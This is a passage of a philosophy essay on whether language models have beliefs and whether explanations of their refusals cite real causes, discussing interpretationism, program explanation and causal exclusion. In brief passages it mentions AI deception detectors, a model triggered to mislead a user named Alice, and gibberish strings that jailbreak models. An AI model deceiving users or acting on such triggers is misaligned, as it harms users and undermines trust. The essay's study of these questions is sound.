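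Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that a thought can cause something only if the system explicitly represents it, but he didn't think this applied to every rule that a system follows. A chess program has to represent the board explicitly, because it computes over representations of the board, but it doesn't have to represent the rules by which it computes. If looking up "get the queen out early" were a step in the program's operation, the rule would have to be written down inside the program, but Dennett's program has no such step. Fodor concluded that the program never has this thought, and that the rule's absence from the code is therefore no problem for his theory.

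Dennett and Fodor could agree about all of the program's code and moves and still disagree about whether "it thinks it should" can be true of a program that merely has the tendency. Ordinary usage favours Dennett to some extent, because we credit people with beliefs they have never considered. Most people believed that the moon isn't made of cheese before anyone asked them. But Fodor's reply seems right about single moves. "It brought the queen out on move four because it thought it should" suggests that a thought came before the move, and no such thought occurred in this program. The tendency summarises many moves, including this one, and it is less clear whether a summary can also explain one of the moves it covers.

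Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a similar example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent could use this pattern even if the program has no internal feature for discovered attacks and each one arises separately from the search. Smith and colleagues don't find this mechanism very plausible for language models, but the example shows that a model could deceive people in a regular way without having any single state for a probe to detect.

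They adopt what they call a pragmatic approach to belief. On this view, a system believes something to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief helps us predict what it does. They say an explicit inner representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

### Who is Marion Starlight?

Some people think language models are more like libraries or photocopiers than like agents, and that a model's words have meaning only because people wrote the text it learned from. Lederman and Mahowald defend this idea against the objection that models write new sentences, but they also raise a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died after an arrest during the Thermidorian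 Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre. But probably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

If the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, its answer makes sense, and so would its answers to further questions using that name. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could instead be a human's, such as the developers', the prompt writer's or the reader's, and find difficulties with each. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

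That conclusion is modest, and the evidence for it is thin. They report one answer from one model and leave checking the training data to later work. In their second, stronger case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. They expect models to manage this but did not test it thoroughly. Attributing the intention to the model is justified only if it helps predict what the model would say next, and testing that takes many follow-up questions.

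Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that systems like ChatGPT have the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from plain observations about what models do, such as answering questions. They then argue that some mental capacities imply others, so a model that answers a question knows something, and a model that knows something has a belief. They present the behaviour as evidence of these states and don't claim that the states consist in behaviour. Critics can reject the starting observation, since much of the dispute is about whether models really *answer* questions in the sense that implies knowledge.

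Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever use a broad account of desire, on which a system needs to have enough of the features typical of desire. These might include a disposition to do what it believes will bring about the thing it desires, or to notice information relevant to that thing. A model could lack pleasure and still have enough of the other features.

Smith and colleagues accept the intentional approach but are more cautious about applying it to models. If you know two of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, you can often work out the third. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety, and so infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, so we have to infer both its beliefs and its aims from the same behaviour. Prompts make this harder, because changing a prompt may alter what the model believes or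 may lead it to play a character who believes something else, and the two can look identical from the text alone.

### Does the pattern need a mechanism to match?

A similar dispute has arisen over grammar. Linguists describe sentences with rules and tree structures that no one has found neatly laid out in a brain or a neural network. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) treat grammatical structures as real patterns in Dennett's sense, and argue that a pattern can be explanatory even when it doesn't map neatly onto any single mechanism. They use beliefs as their example, because they doubt that anything in the head consistently corresponds to a belief.

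Raphaël Millière, one of the commentators, is sympathetic to Futrell and Mahowald but thinks they undersell what researchers could learn by looking inside the models. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), he had suggested that such work could show whether and how models implement rules of syntax, in much finer detail than earlier methods allowed. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but expect messier answers. They point out that a sufficiently flexible method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there.

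This is mostly a difference in emphasis. If a network turned out to produce grammatical sentences by an unfamiliar method, the grammar would still describe which sentences it produces, but linguists would have to give up the claim that the network builds a tree for each sentence. "The model judged the request harmful" can mean either that the model responds to harmfulness or that it goes through a step of judging harm, and people seldom say which they mean.

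### One number behind sixteen answers

Much of the argument so far has relied on anecdotes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set out to measure how well beliefs predict what a model does. They used three kinds of problem, each with an unknown yes-or-no fact:

- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The model received data from a US health survey, such as age, blood pressure history and weight.
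- Is this player the werewolf? The model read the transcript of a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, as one of the innocent players would have seen it.
- Did one version of a social science experiment produce a higher average result than another? The model read what the participants had seen.

There were 500 cases of each kind, and for each case they put 16 separate questions to the model. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was plain, for example whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four different cut-offs in three ways each. One way was "screen if the probability is at least 10%". Another was a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of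 disease, the bet is worth taking when

9*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is again when *p* is more than 10%. The last way was to say that missing a case is nine times as costly as a false alarm, which gives the same cut-off once more.

If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, one number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore assigned each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 and supposed that the chance of a "yes" to decision *j* follows

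logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The values of α and β belong to the question and stay the same for every patient, while *z* belongs to the patient and stays the same for every question. The rule that β must be positive matters a lot. A single number could encode any pattern of answers at all if the link between number and answer were flexible enough. Here a higher *z* can only make "yes" more likely, as a stronger belief should.

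They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others, estimating *z* from the three likelihood questions alone and using it to predict the 13 decisions, then doing the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked a pair of cases correctly, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The nine models tested ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the models' answers. The predictions were much less accurate for the weaker models.

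A harder test was to predict types of answer that had not been used to fit the formula. It was fitted on two of the three ways of presenting a cut-off and used to predict the third, or fitted on two kinds of problem and used to predict the remaining one. For the best models, these predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, so there was no sign that the likelihood answers and the decisions depended on different things.

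Smolin and Wilder also found that the best models can report their own degree of belief quite well. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same. They suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

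Part of what a model believes about a patient may belong to one conversation and not to the network as a whole. In a further experiment, two of the models each reasoned about a case five separate times and gave five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, and they leave open whether a belief has to rest on a particular kind of internal state. They studied only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and they warn against assuming that models form or revise beliefs as people do.

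Another reason for caution is that the prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a capable model could work out a new probability in writing each time and compare it with the cut-off. Someone who thinks of a belief as a lasting state might say that the experiment measured only the agreement between 16 separate estimates. An interpretationist can accept this because, on that view, a large part of believing something is being disposed to reach the same estimate whenever the question comes up.

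The instructions also supplied the aims, so only the beliefs had to be inferred. This avoids the difficulty Smith and colleagues describe. But to explain a refusal by a judgement of harm, we also have to suppose that the model is disposed to avoid harm, and the prompt didn't supply that aim. The results show that attributing beliefs to strong models can be precise and predictive, but they don't test attributions of aims.

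### Watching the fish hunt

Friedman and Duede object to a popular way of looking for beliefs, desires and intentions in a network. Researchers list the features such a state should have, then search the activations for something that has them. They think the resulting mappings between mental states and activations are too fragile. In work on a model that played the board game Othello, for instance, the results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled each square "black" or "white", or by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

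When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it may have an internal feature for "hat", the planned last word, while "cat" still influences how the line develops. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this kind of influence as evidence that the "hat" feature is not a full commitment, as a human intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another open. To tell whether "cat" is a fallback or a sign of indecision, you would have to look beyond the feature to what the system does across a range of situations.

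They borrow their alternative from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find their way in the dark. Researchers had mapped how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They then watched the fish catching prey and realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. This observation led them to test local signals, which revealed an entire filtering mechanism inside the fish that they would otherwise have missed.

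A language model's natural habitat, on this account, is conversation. Researchers can vary its training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains. In one experiment that Friedman and Duede describe, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions on matters such as a ban on single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Anyone deploying a model would want to know about such shifts, whether or not they think models have beliefs.

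Friedman and Duede are making a claim about method. They recommend studying behaviour while largely setting aside whether models have mental states, and they allow that work on mechanisms can contribute. Someone who thinks a belief must be a distinct inner state could follow their advice fully, to find out which inner state is the belief.

Cappelen and Dever more firmly reject searching inside the network. They imagine a module that constrains what a brain does but isn't part of its neural circuitry. Someone who studied only the neurons would never find the module, though it would be essential to explaining how the brain works. The example shows that researchers can look for a cause in the wrong place. But the module is still a cause, so the example gives no reason to think that a psychological explanation could do without one.

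### Alike on every trial

Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Suppose a second model gives Alice wrong answers because it aims to mislead her. In a thousand trial conversations, both models tell Alice the same falsehoods and tell everyone else the truth. Does interpretationism imply that they have the same aims?

It doesn't, because the view covers what the models would do as well as what they have done. Suppose Alice announces that she will believe the opposite of whatever she hears. The first model will keep giving her wrong answers, but the second should switch to the truth, since that would now mislead her. The models differ in this way even if nobody runs the trial. The thousand conversations were weak evidence about aims because both hypotheses predicted the same results. Friedman and Duede ask for "severe" tests, which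 a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Alice's announcement is a reasonable attempt at such a test.

Presumably, something about the second model's weights, together with the software that runs them, makes it true now that the model would switch. A network's dispositions depend on how it works inside, but interpretationism still doesn't require any particular internal organisation. Two networks with nothing in common inside would have the same beliefs if they responded alike to every possible input. This is close to the some-realiser demand, which also requires only some internal property or other. However, the some-realiser demand requires that property to produce the behaviour on the occasion in question, while an interpretationist needs only the overall pattern.

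An interpretationist also has to limit "what if" questions to those about the model's behaviour, such as what it would say if Alice announced this. What it would say if we removed a direction from its activations depends on how the network is built, and two models that respond alike to every prompt could respond differently to that change. If such questions counted, interpretationism would become a view about which inner causes a model must have.

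Possible inputs also can't all count equally. A model will accept any string of tokens, and researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that get some models to comply with harmful requests. Arguably, these strings shouldn't count against the claim that a model is disposed to refuse, since we don't say that a man lacks a belief because a blow to the head would stop him acting on it. Friedman and Duede's focus on realistic conversation suggests a sensible limit, but somebody has to decide what counts as realistic, and whether a model has a given belief could then depend on that decision.

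The view has more difficulty when two reasons favour the same action, as they did for the poisoner with two motives. Suppose that a model refuses to write a phishing email that is both harmful and against its provider's policy, and that either reason would have been enough. An interpreter has finer evidence here than whether a poison was painless, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If removing the harm cut the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to 90%, while removing the policy cut it only to 99.8%, that would suggest that harm usually matters more.

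But it wouldn't settle what caused this refusal. A process that responds to the policy might have produced it and shut off the process that responds to harm before that one had any effect. Another network might do the reverse and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Dennett could say that there is no further fact about which reason led either model to refuse, just as there may be none about which of two interpretations fits a person best. That is easier to accept about a person, because nobody can examine a brain in enough detail to check. With a network, researchers could in principle find that only one of the processes affected the refusal, and it would be odd to insist that they had learned nothing about why the model refused.

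## Can a property explain behaviour without causing it?

"Somebody threw a stone" can be a good explanation of a broken window. It is false if nobody threw anything, so it is a claim about what caused the damage, even though it doesn't identify the thrower. "The model refused because it judged the request harmful" might be similar. It would be false unless something inside the model produced the refusal in the right way, but a person could give this explanation without knowing what that something was.

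Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit set out a general theory of such explanations in "Program Explanation: A General Perspective" (1990). They hold that a property can be part of a causal explanation of an effect even if other properties alone produce that effect.

Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, traces the theory to a puzzle about beliefs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is chemically different from water. A thirsty woman on Earth believes that there is water in her glass. Her double on the other planet has exactly the same things going on in her head, but her belief is about the other liquid. What people believe therefore depends partly on their surroundings. The puzzle is how the woman's belief can explain why she reached for the glass, when only what goes on in her head can send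 signals to her muscles.

If Dretske was right that a state gets its meaning from how it was recruited, language models raise the same puzzle, because their states are recruited during training, which is over by the time a user asks for a phishing email.

### Pegs, flasks and uranium

Jackson and Pettit thought that ordinary physical explanations raise a similar problem. Suppose you try to push a square peg into a round hole whose diameter equals the side of the peg. The peg won't go in because it's square, so its corners stick out past the rim. But when you push, particular bits of wood at the corners press against particular bits of the board, and this stops the peg. If you turn the peg a little and try again, different bits of the board stop it.

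A sealed glass flask might crack because the water inside has reached boiling point, but a few molecules cause the crack by hitting a weak spot hard enough to break the bonds there. Similarly, a piece of uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying, but all the radiation comes from particular atoms, and the general fact that some atoms are decaying isn't an additional source.

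These examples are a problem if we accept several plausible assumptions. A causal explanation has to cite a causally relevant property. The obvious way for a property to be relevant is to be causally efficacious, which means that the effect occurs at least partly in virtue of it. Squareness and temperature appear in perfectly good causal explanations. However, Jackson and Pettit also propose a test that squareness and temperature fail. According to this test, a property *F* is not efficacious in producing an effect if there is a different property *G* such that:

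1. *F* is efficacious only if *G* is.
2. The presence of *F* doesn't help to produce the presence of *G*, as an earlier link in a chain would.
3. *F* doesn't combine with *G* to produce the effect, as a partner would.

The three conditions must all hold at once. In the flask example, *F* is the water's temperature and *G* is the motion of the molecules that broke the glass. The temperature can have cracked the flask only if some molecules did. It didn't set those molecules moving, since the water's temperature is a matter of how vigorously its molecules move. It also didn't add any force to theirs.

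The burner under the flask also broke the glass only by way of the molecules, but it made them move faster, so the second condition doesn't hold and the test doesn't rule the burner out as a cause. The test doesn't rule out a scratch in the glass either, because the scratch and the impact combined to start the crack.

The temperature could not explain the crack if only efficacious properties were relevant. Jackson and Pettit propose that a property can also be relevant by ensuring, or making probable, that some efficacious property is present. At boiling point, some molecules will almost certainly hit the glass hard enough to break it. If the ones that broke it had missed, others would have done so soon afterwards.

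In a sample of uranium, this kind of link can be very strong even though no particular atom is likely to decay. A milligram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ atoms, of which about twelve decay each second. Any one atom has about a 5 in 10¹⁸ chance of decaying in the next second, but the chance that no atom decays is less than one in 100,000.

Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the crack. They are comparing it to a computer program, which ensures that a sum appears on the screen, while electrical events in the machine produce it. A **program explanation** cites the property that programs for the effect, and a **process explanation** cites the properties that caused it.

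A process explanation of the crack would describe the few molecules that broke the glass. It would be more detailed than the program explanation, but it could leave out the other ways the crack might have happened. Demeter says a program explanation covers a range of possible situations, each of which could have produced the result, and one of which did. Someone who knew only the paths of those few molecules wouldn't know that the flask would have cracked even without them.

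The theory also covers the thirsty woman. Her belief that the glass contains water depends on her surroundings, but having it ensures that she is in some brain state that makes her reach for the glass when she is thirsty. That brain state moves her arm. Her double reaches for a glass without having any belief about water, which is consistent with the theory because it allows other things to ensure a suitable cause too.

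### A cause that nobody has to identify

In *The Common Mind* (1993), Pettit states three conditions for a property to program for an effect. Macdonald and Macdonald (2007), in *Beyond Program Explanation*, quote them in full. In simpler words, they are:

1. Whenever something has the higher property, it also has some lower property that goes with it, and the higher one doesn't cause the lower one to be there.
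2. In the circumstances, all or most of these lower properties generally produce effects of the kind in question.
3. The lower property that was there on this occasion did produce the effect.

Pettit's eraser example is closer to the psychological case than the flask is. An eraser bends because it's elastic, and its molecular structure realises its elasticity, meaning that being elastic amounts to having that structure in this eraser. By contrast, a few fast molecules don't amount to a boiling temperature. If a model's judgement programs for its refusal, the activations that produce the refusal are also supposed to realise the judgement on that occasion.

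Program explanation is therefore a form of the some-realiser demand. Nobody has to identify the activations responsible, but researchers who look inside the network could still show that a particular program explanation is wrong.

Suppose the phishing email is both harmful and against the provider's policy, and the process that responds to the policy produces the refusal and shuts off the process that responds to harm. The model judged the request harmful, and that judgement would normally have been enough for a refusal, but its realiser didn't produce this one. So "it refused because it judged the request harmful" is false. Jackson and Pettit can easily explain why, which was difficult for an interpretationist.

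They say much less about whether the model judged anything. Their theory allows many kinds of properties to program for an effect, including disjunctive ones, such as being *either* this *or* that. In a model with nothing but hundreds of unconnected triggers, having at least one trigger go off programs for refusal just as boiling programs for the crack. We would need a theory of judgement or representation to tell whether having a trigger go off amounts to judging a request harmful. Block's look-up machine raises the same difficulty, since its stored refusals also have causes inside the machine.

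### Three patterns of activation

The numbers below are invented, but they make the theory easier to apply to a model.

Suppose that whenever a certain model takes a request to be harmful, it has one of three patterns of activation, *a*, *b* or *c*. Pattern *a* occurs in 60% of these cases, *b* in 30% and *c* in 10%. Both *a* and *b* always lead to a refusal, but *c* never does. Then the probability that the model refuses, given that it takes the request to be harmful, is

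0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

A model that takes a request to be harmful will probably refuse, but it may not. Taking the request to be harmful would program for refusal in the strict sense, by ensuring it, if *c* also led to refusals or never occurred.

You ask this model for a phishing email, pattern *a* occurs, and the model refuses. "Pattern *a* produced the refusal" is the process explanation. "It took the request to be harmful" is a program explanation, which is true because *a* realises that property and produced the refusal. From the program explanation and the percentages alone, you could work out that the pattern responsible was *a* with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and otherwise *b*. But you couldn't tell just from knowing *a* was responsible that the model would still have refused with *b* in its place.

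Sometimes *c* occurs and the model writes the email. At other times *c* occurs but the model refuses anyway, because the request mentions a banned topic. In those cases the model takes the request to be harmful and refuses, but that isn't why it refuses.

"Most" in Pettit's phrase "at least most of them" must be judged by how often the realisers occur, not by how many kinds there are. If *c* is really a family of a hundred rare patterns, each occurring in 0.1% of cases, then 100 of the 102 realisers don't lead to refusals, although the model still refuses 90% of the time.

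But how often they occur depends on what people type. Suppose *c* occurs only when somebody writes the request in verse. If verse becomes popular and the share of *c* rises to 70%, then taking a request to be harmful leads to a refusal only 30% of the time, even though the network hasn't changed. It would be very strange if other people's requests in verse could change why the model refused your request in prose. Pettit's conditions allow for this because they concern what the realisers produce "in the given circumstances". *c* never occurs when the request is in prose, so for these requests the property programs for refusal strictly.

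We still have to decide which circumstances count. If we could choose "circumstances in which pattern *a* occurs", any property that ever accompanies *a* would program for refusal. A sensible rule is to describe the circumstances without mentioning the patterns, as "requests in prose" does.

One might object that a property needs more than this to be relevant. Suppose *c* never occurs, so the model always refuses when it takes a request to be harmful. Then the property of taking a request to be harmful *on a Tuesday* also ensures a refusal, whichever pattern realises it, even though the day makes no difference. So an effect can follow from every realiser of a property even when part of the property is irrelevant to the effect.

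A property can also be relevant when most of its realisers don't produce the effect. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of brain damage. Most people with untreated syphilis never get it, but if someone does, the syphilis is a good explanation. Suppose that in the invented model only *c* leads to refusals, and that the model refuses only when it takes a request to be harmful. A refusal is then only 10% likely when the model takes a request to be harmful. When the model does refuse, it still seems right to say it refused because it took the request to be harmful.

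Jackson and Pettit could answer both points by comparing what happens with and without the property. Without syphilis the chance of paresis is zero, so having syphilis raises it. If we remove "on a Tuesday" and keep the rest, the model refuses as often as before, so we should leave the day out of the explanation. These repairs seem good to me, but they add to Pettit's three conditions, which don't mention what happens without the property. Ensuring a suitable cause is then only part of what makes a property relevant.

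### "Because it's disposed to refuse"

Some properties ensure a suitable cause too easily. Jackson and Pettit discuss a glass that breaks because it's fragile. A thing is fragile, roughly, if it has some property that makes it break when knocked. So a fragile glass has, by definition, a property of the kind needed to explain the break.

Macdonald and Macdonald show how to write a definition of this kind in logical notation, using solubility:

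*x* is soluble if and only if ∃*F*(*Fx* & ∀*y*(*Fy* & *y* is placed in water → *y* dissolves)).

In words, *x* has some property *F* such that anything with *F* dissolves if it is placed in water. If we replace "is placed in water" with "receives a request like this" and "dissolves" with "refuses", we get a definition of being disposed to refuse. "It refused because it's disposed to refuse" therefore meets the conditions for a program explanation, provided that the property underlying the disposition helped cause the refusal.

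It gives us some information, since it implies that the refusal wasn't a fluke or the work of a separate filter. But it adds nothing once we know the mechanism. Pettit says this about the eraser, whose elasticity we can infer from its molecular structure, and he excludes such cases by requiring a programming property to be "significant".

The explanation "It took the request to be harmful" does better in the invented model. Suppose researchers have traced every step from pattern *a* to the refusal. They can infer the disposition, because they know that anything with *a* would refuse. They can't yet infer that *b* also occurs when requests are harmful, or that the model would refuse a request that produced *b*. They could discover both facts by studying the whole network, but they would then have found what *a* and *b* have in common, which is what the psychological explanation was about.

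Bliss and Fernández (2010) argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that the difficulty goes further, because Jackson and Pettit overlook a difference between higher-level and higher-order properties. On their view, Jackson and Pettit's theory works for explanations that cite higher-level properties but not for most that cite higher-order ones.

Philosophers don't use "higher-level" and "higher-order" consistently. For Macdonald and Macdonald, a thing has a higher-level property in virtue of having other properties, while a higher-order property is strictly a property of a property. But many philosophers also call a property "higher-order" if having it means having some other property that plays a certain role, as with solubility. They often define mental states this way. Pain, for example, might be the state of being in some state that injuries cause and that makes people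 wince and complain.

If "judging the request harmful" is defined by what it causes, it could be as unhelpful an explanation as fragility. Suppose it means "being in some state that harmful requests bring about and that causes refusals". Then saying that the model refused because it judged the request harmful amounts to saying that it refused because it was in a state that causes refusals. We learn something about where the state came from, but its link to refusal is true by definition.

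The best reply is that the role of a judgement has many parts. As well as refusing, a model that judges a request harmful should tend to say yes if asked whether the email could hurt anyone, and to warn a user who seems to be the email's target. We could define the judgement by these other effects and leave refusal out. It would then be a discovery that states with this role also cause refusals. If the judgement can't be defined this way, Bliss and Fernández's objection is serious, because the theory would be weakest for the psychological explanations it was meant to defend.

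### How far down do the causes go?

The motion of a molecule presumably depends on its particles in the same way that temperature depends on molecules. So if we take the test for efficacy at face value, only the most basic physical properties would be efficacious, and almost every explanation would be a program explanation.

Demeter points out that Jackson and Pettit accept this but also allow a more relaxed reading, on which a property is efficacious only relative to some higher one. Mental properties can count as efficacious relative to social ones, nervous-system properties relative to mental ones, and chemical properties relative to nervous-system ones. Which properties we count as efficacious then depends on the explanation we want to give.

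In a language model, the judgement that a request is harmful might program for a high value along a "harmfulness direction". Researchers say they have found directions of this kind in some models. Relative to the judgement, an explanation that cites this value is a process explanation. But very different lists of activations can have the same value along a direction **d**. For example, if a network has only two activations and **d** is (0.6, 0.8), the lists (5, 0), (1, 3) and (−3, 6) all have a value of 3. The value for the second list is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.

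Relative to the individual activations, then, having a value of 3 looks like the water's temperature. It can be efficacious only if the activations are, and it neither produces them nor adds to what they do. It programs for whatever they produce. Different chips can store the activations, which are numbers, as different electrical states, so the activations are themselves programming properties relative to the hardware.

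A later unit in the network may, however, add up these same products and output 3. Its output is a new activation that comes after the others and affects what happens next, whereas the network has the value along the direction as soon as it has the activations.

We therefore shouldn't reject the explanation "it judged the request harmful" just because the harmfulness direction caused the refusal at a lower level. By the same reasoning, we would have to reject the direction in favour of the activations, and the activations in favour of the voltages. There might be other reasons to think that the direction is real and the judgement isn't. For example, the direction might respond to rude requests as strongly as to harmful ones.

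The relaxed reading doesn't even require a lowest level. Demeter uses this to distinguish Jackson and Pettit's theory from that of Jaegwon Kim, who is known for arguing that physical causes leave irreducible mental properties with nothing to cause. Kim once said that program explanation was essentially his own view, on which a higher-level property gets its causal power from whatever realises it. Demeter replies that if every level got its power only from the one below, there would have to be a lowest level with power of its own. Jackson and Pettit's theory requires only a level below the one they are explaining.

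But if "efficacious" is a relative term, a judgement can be efficacious relative to something at a higher level, such as a company's refusal rate. That makes it harder to justify denying that the judgement causes the refusal.

### One event with two properties

Macdonald and Macdonald reject Jackson and Pettit's claim that mental properties do not cause behaviour. They think Jackson and Pettit make this claim to avoid saying that every action has two complete causes, one mental and one physical.

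Their main argument concerns what it means for one thing to "ensure" another. Suppose that the model's judging the request harmful and its having pattern *a* are two separate events. One event would naturally ensure another by causing it, as dropping a vase ensures that it breaks, so Pettit's claim that the higher property ensures the lower one *non-causally* looks mysterious. If the judgement and the pattern are the same event, the mystery disappears, but then that event produced the refusal, so the judgement was a cause.

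They also object to Pettit's explanation of why the realisers of a belief all tend to produce the right behaviour. He says that evolution, and perhaps culture, designed us this way. But natural selection favours properties because of their effects, so Macdonald and Macdonald think it odd to rely on selection while denying that the mental property has effects.

Jackson and Pettit have a reasonable answer about design. If training recruited both *a* and *b* in the way Dretske described, it gave them the same role by acting on the effects of each, and the judgement did not need to have any further effect.

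One fact can ensure another without causing it. The fact that somebody in a family ate the last slice of cake ensures that a particular member ate it, but didn't cause that person to eat it. In the same way, if being in a mental state just means being in some state with the right role, then having the mental state ensures that there is a state with that role. Macdonald and Macdonald accept that this kind of ensuring makes sense, but they think it leads naturally to their own view, that a single event has both properties.

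They compare this with a red box, which is coloured just by being red. The red thing and the coloured thing are the same box. Similarly, an event can be a thought about Vienna just by being a certain brain event. The mental and physical properties are still different, just as being red and being coloured are. On their view, causes are events, so if the brain event caused you to book a flight, the thought about Vienna did too, because it is the same event.

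This can work even if a state's meaning depends on its history. In *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, Macdonald and Macdonald imagine three butterflies with the same bottle-green wings. The first has them because the colour warns predators that it tastes awful, the second because the colour hid its ancestors among green leaves, and the third for no biological reason. They say that for the first butterfly, having warning colours is the same thing as having green wings with that history. Similarly, a pattern of activations that training shaped to indicate harm could be a judgement of harm, even though the same pattern would not be one in a copy of the network that arose by chance.

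On this view, however, a property can very easily have an instance that causes something. Suppose a 7-pound rock breaks a window that any rock of at least 5 pounds would have broken. The rock is an instance of weighing over 5 pounds and also of weighing over 2 pounds, so both properties have an instance that broke the window. But only the first property explains the break, because a 3-pound rock would have bounced off.

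Another example they take from Ned Block is more awkward for them. When an object's free electrons speed up, its thermal and electrical conductivity both rise. Suppose the rise in thermal conductivity sets off an explosion. If the two rises are one event, the rise in electrical conductivity also caused the explosion, which sounds wrong. In a network, a single pattern might realise both "takes the request to be harmful" and "takes the request to be about email". If the pattern causes a refusal, then both cause it.

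Macdonald and Macdonald reply by distinguishing causing an effect from explaining it. A property is relevant to an effect only if an instance of it caused the effect and the property belongs to a general pattern of the right kind for that effect. If the model refuses harmful requests, whether about email or bombs, but helps with harmless emails, then being harmful belongs to such a pattern and being about email doesn't.

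Jackson and Pettit would also conclude that "it took the request to be harmful" is the better explanation, but by looking at the other realisers. Other activations that realise "takes the request to be harmful" also tend to produce refusals, while most that realise "takes the request to be about email" don't. Much of the disagreement between the two theories is about the word "efficacious". Jackson and Pettit call a property efficacious if the effect occurs in virtue of *that property*, while Macdonald and Macdonald require only that an event with the property caused the effect. One could consistently say that the model's judgement, as an event, caused the refusal in virtue of its activations, and that the judgement explains the refusal because other activations that realise it would have had the same result.

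Pettit objects to identifying the judgement with its realiser in this way, because the belief would then be relevant only as a certain neural or electronic state, not as that belief. Macdonald and Macdonald answer that he confuses what makes an event a cause with what makes a property worth citing. Their answer seems right, since we can know that the 7-pound rock broke the window and still have to decide which fact about its weight to mention.

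Another objection to Jackson and Pettit doesn't depend on how we count events. On several popular theories of causation, a judgement that programs for a refusal is a cause of it. James Woodward, for example, holds roughly that one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. If we could stop the model from taking the request to be harmful, and it then wrote the email, the judgement would count as a cause on his theory, even though it had its effect only through activations. Jackson and Pettit would have to reject such theories or stop denying that the judgement causes the refusal. If they gave up the denial, they could keep nearly everything else, including the claim that nobody has to identify the activations, but they would need another way to avoid saying that the refusal had two complete causes.

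## Can a psychological state be a cause if the computation already explains the output?

The worry about two complete causes comes from Kim's argument that irreducible mental properties cause nothing. Kim doesn't deny that people have beliefs. His point is that the brain seems able to move the arm without any help from them. Here is the argument for a language model's refusal:

1. Judging a request harmful is not the same property as any one pattern of activations, because different patterns can realise it.
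2. The judgement *supervenes* on the activations, which means that two cases can't differ in the judgement without also differing in the activations.
3. On this occasion, the pattern that realised the judgement was causally sufficient for the refusal.
4. If one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no different property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. So the judgement didn't cause the refusal.

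If Dretske is right about meaning, premise 2 should mention the model's training as well as its activations. But that does little to show that the judgement causes the output, since the output depends on the network's current weights and activations.

For people, premise 3 rests on causal closure, the assumption that physical effects have sufficient physical causes. Researchers can check something similar in a network by saving all the activations at one layer and running the later layers again. They get the same probabilities for the next token, without a separate judgement changing the arithmetic. The software usually picks the token partly at random, so a strict version of the premise would also include the random number.

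Premise 4 is the **exclusion principle**. Its supporters usually allow exceptions for cases like two gunmen whose bullets hit the victim at the same moment, but it would be very odd if every refusal were caused that way. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim calling a closely related principle "virtually an analytic truth with not much content".

The argument can't show that activations caused the refusal instead of a judgement. If it rules out the judgement as a cause, it also rules out the activations and leaves only the voltages in the chip.

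The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes several kinds of reply to the problem. Some philosophers change the account of events and properties. Macdonald and Macdonald, for example, say that one event can be both mental and physical. Others change the account of causation. If this second reply works, the judgement can be a cause in its own right.

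### A pigeon that pecks at red

Woodward's theory of causation, called interventionism, starts from the way people test whether a switch controls a lamp, which is by flipping it. He defines an intervention as a change from outside that can affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't produce one, so the barometer's reading isn't a cause of the storm.

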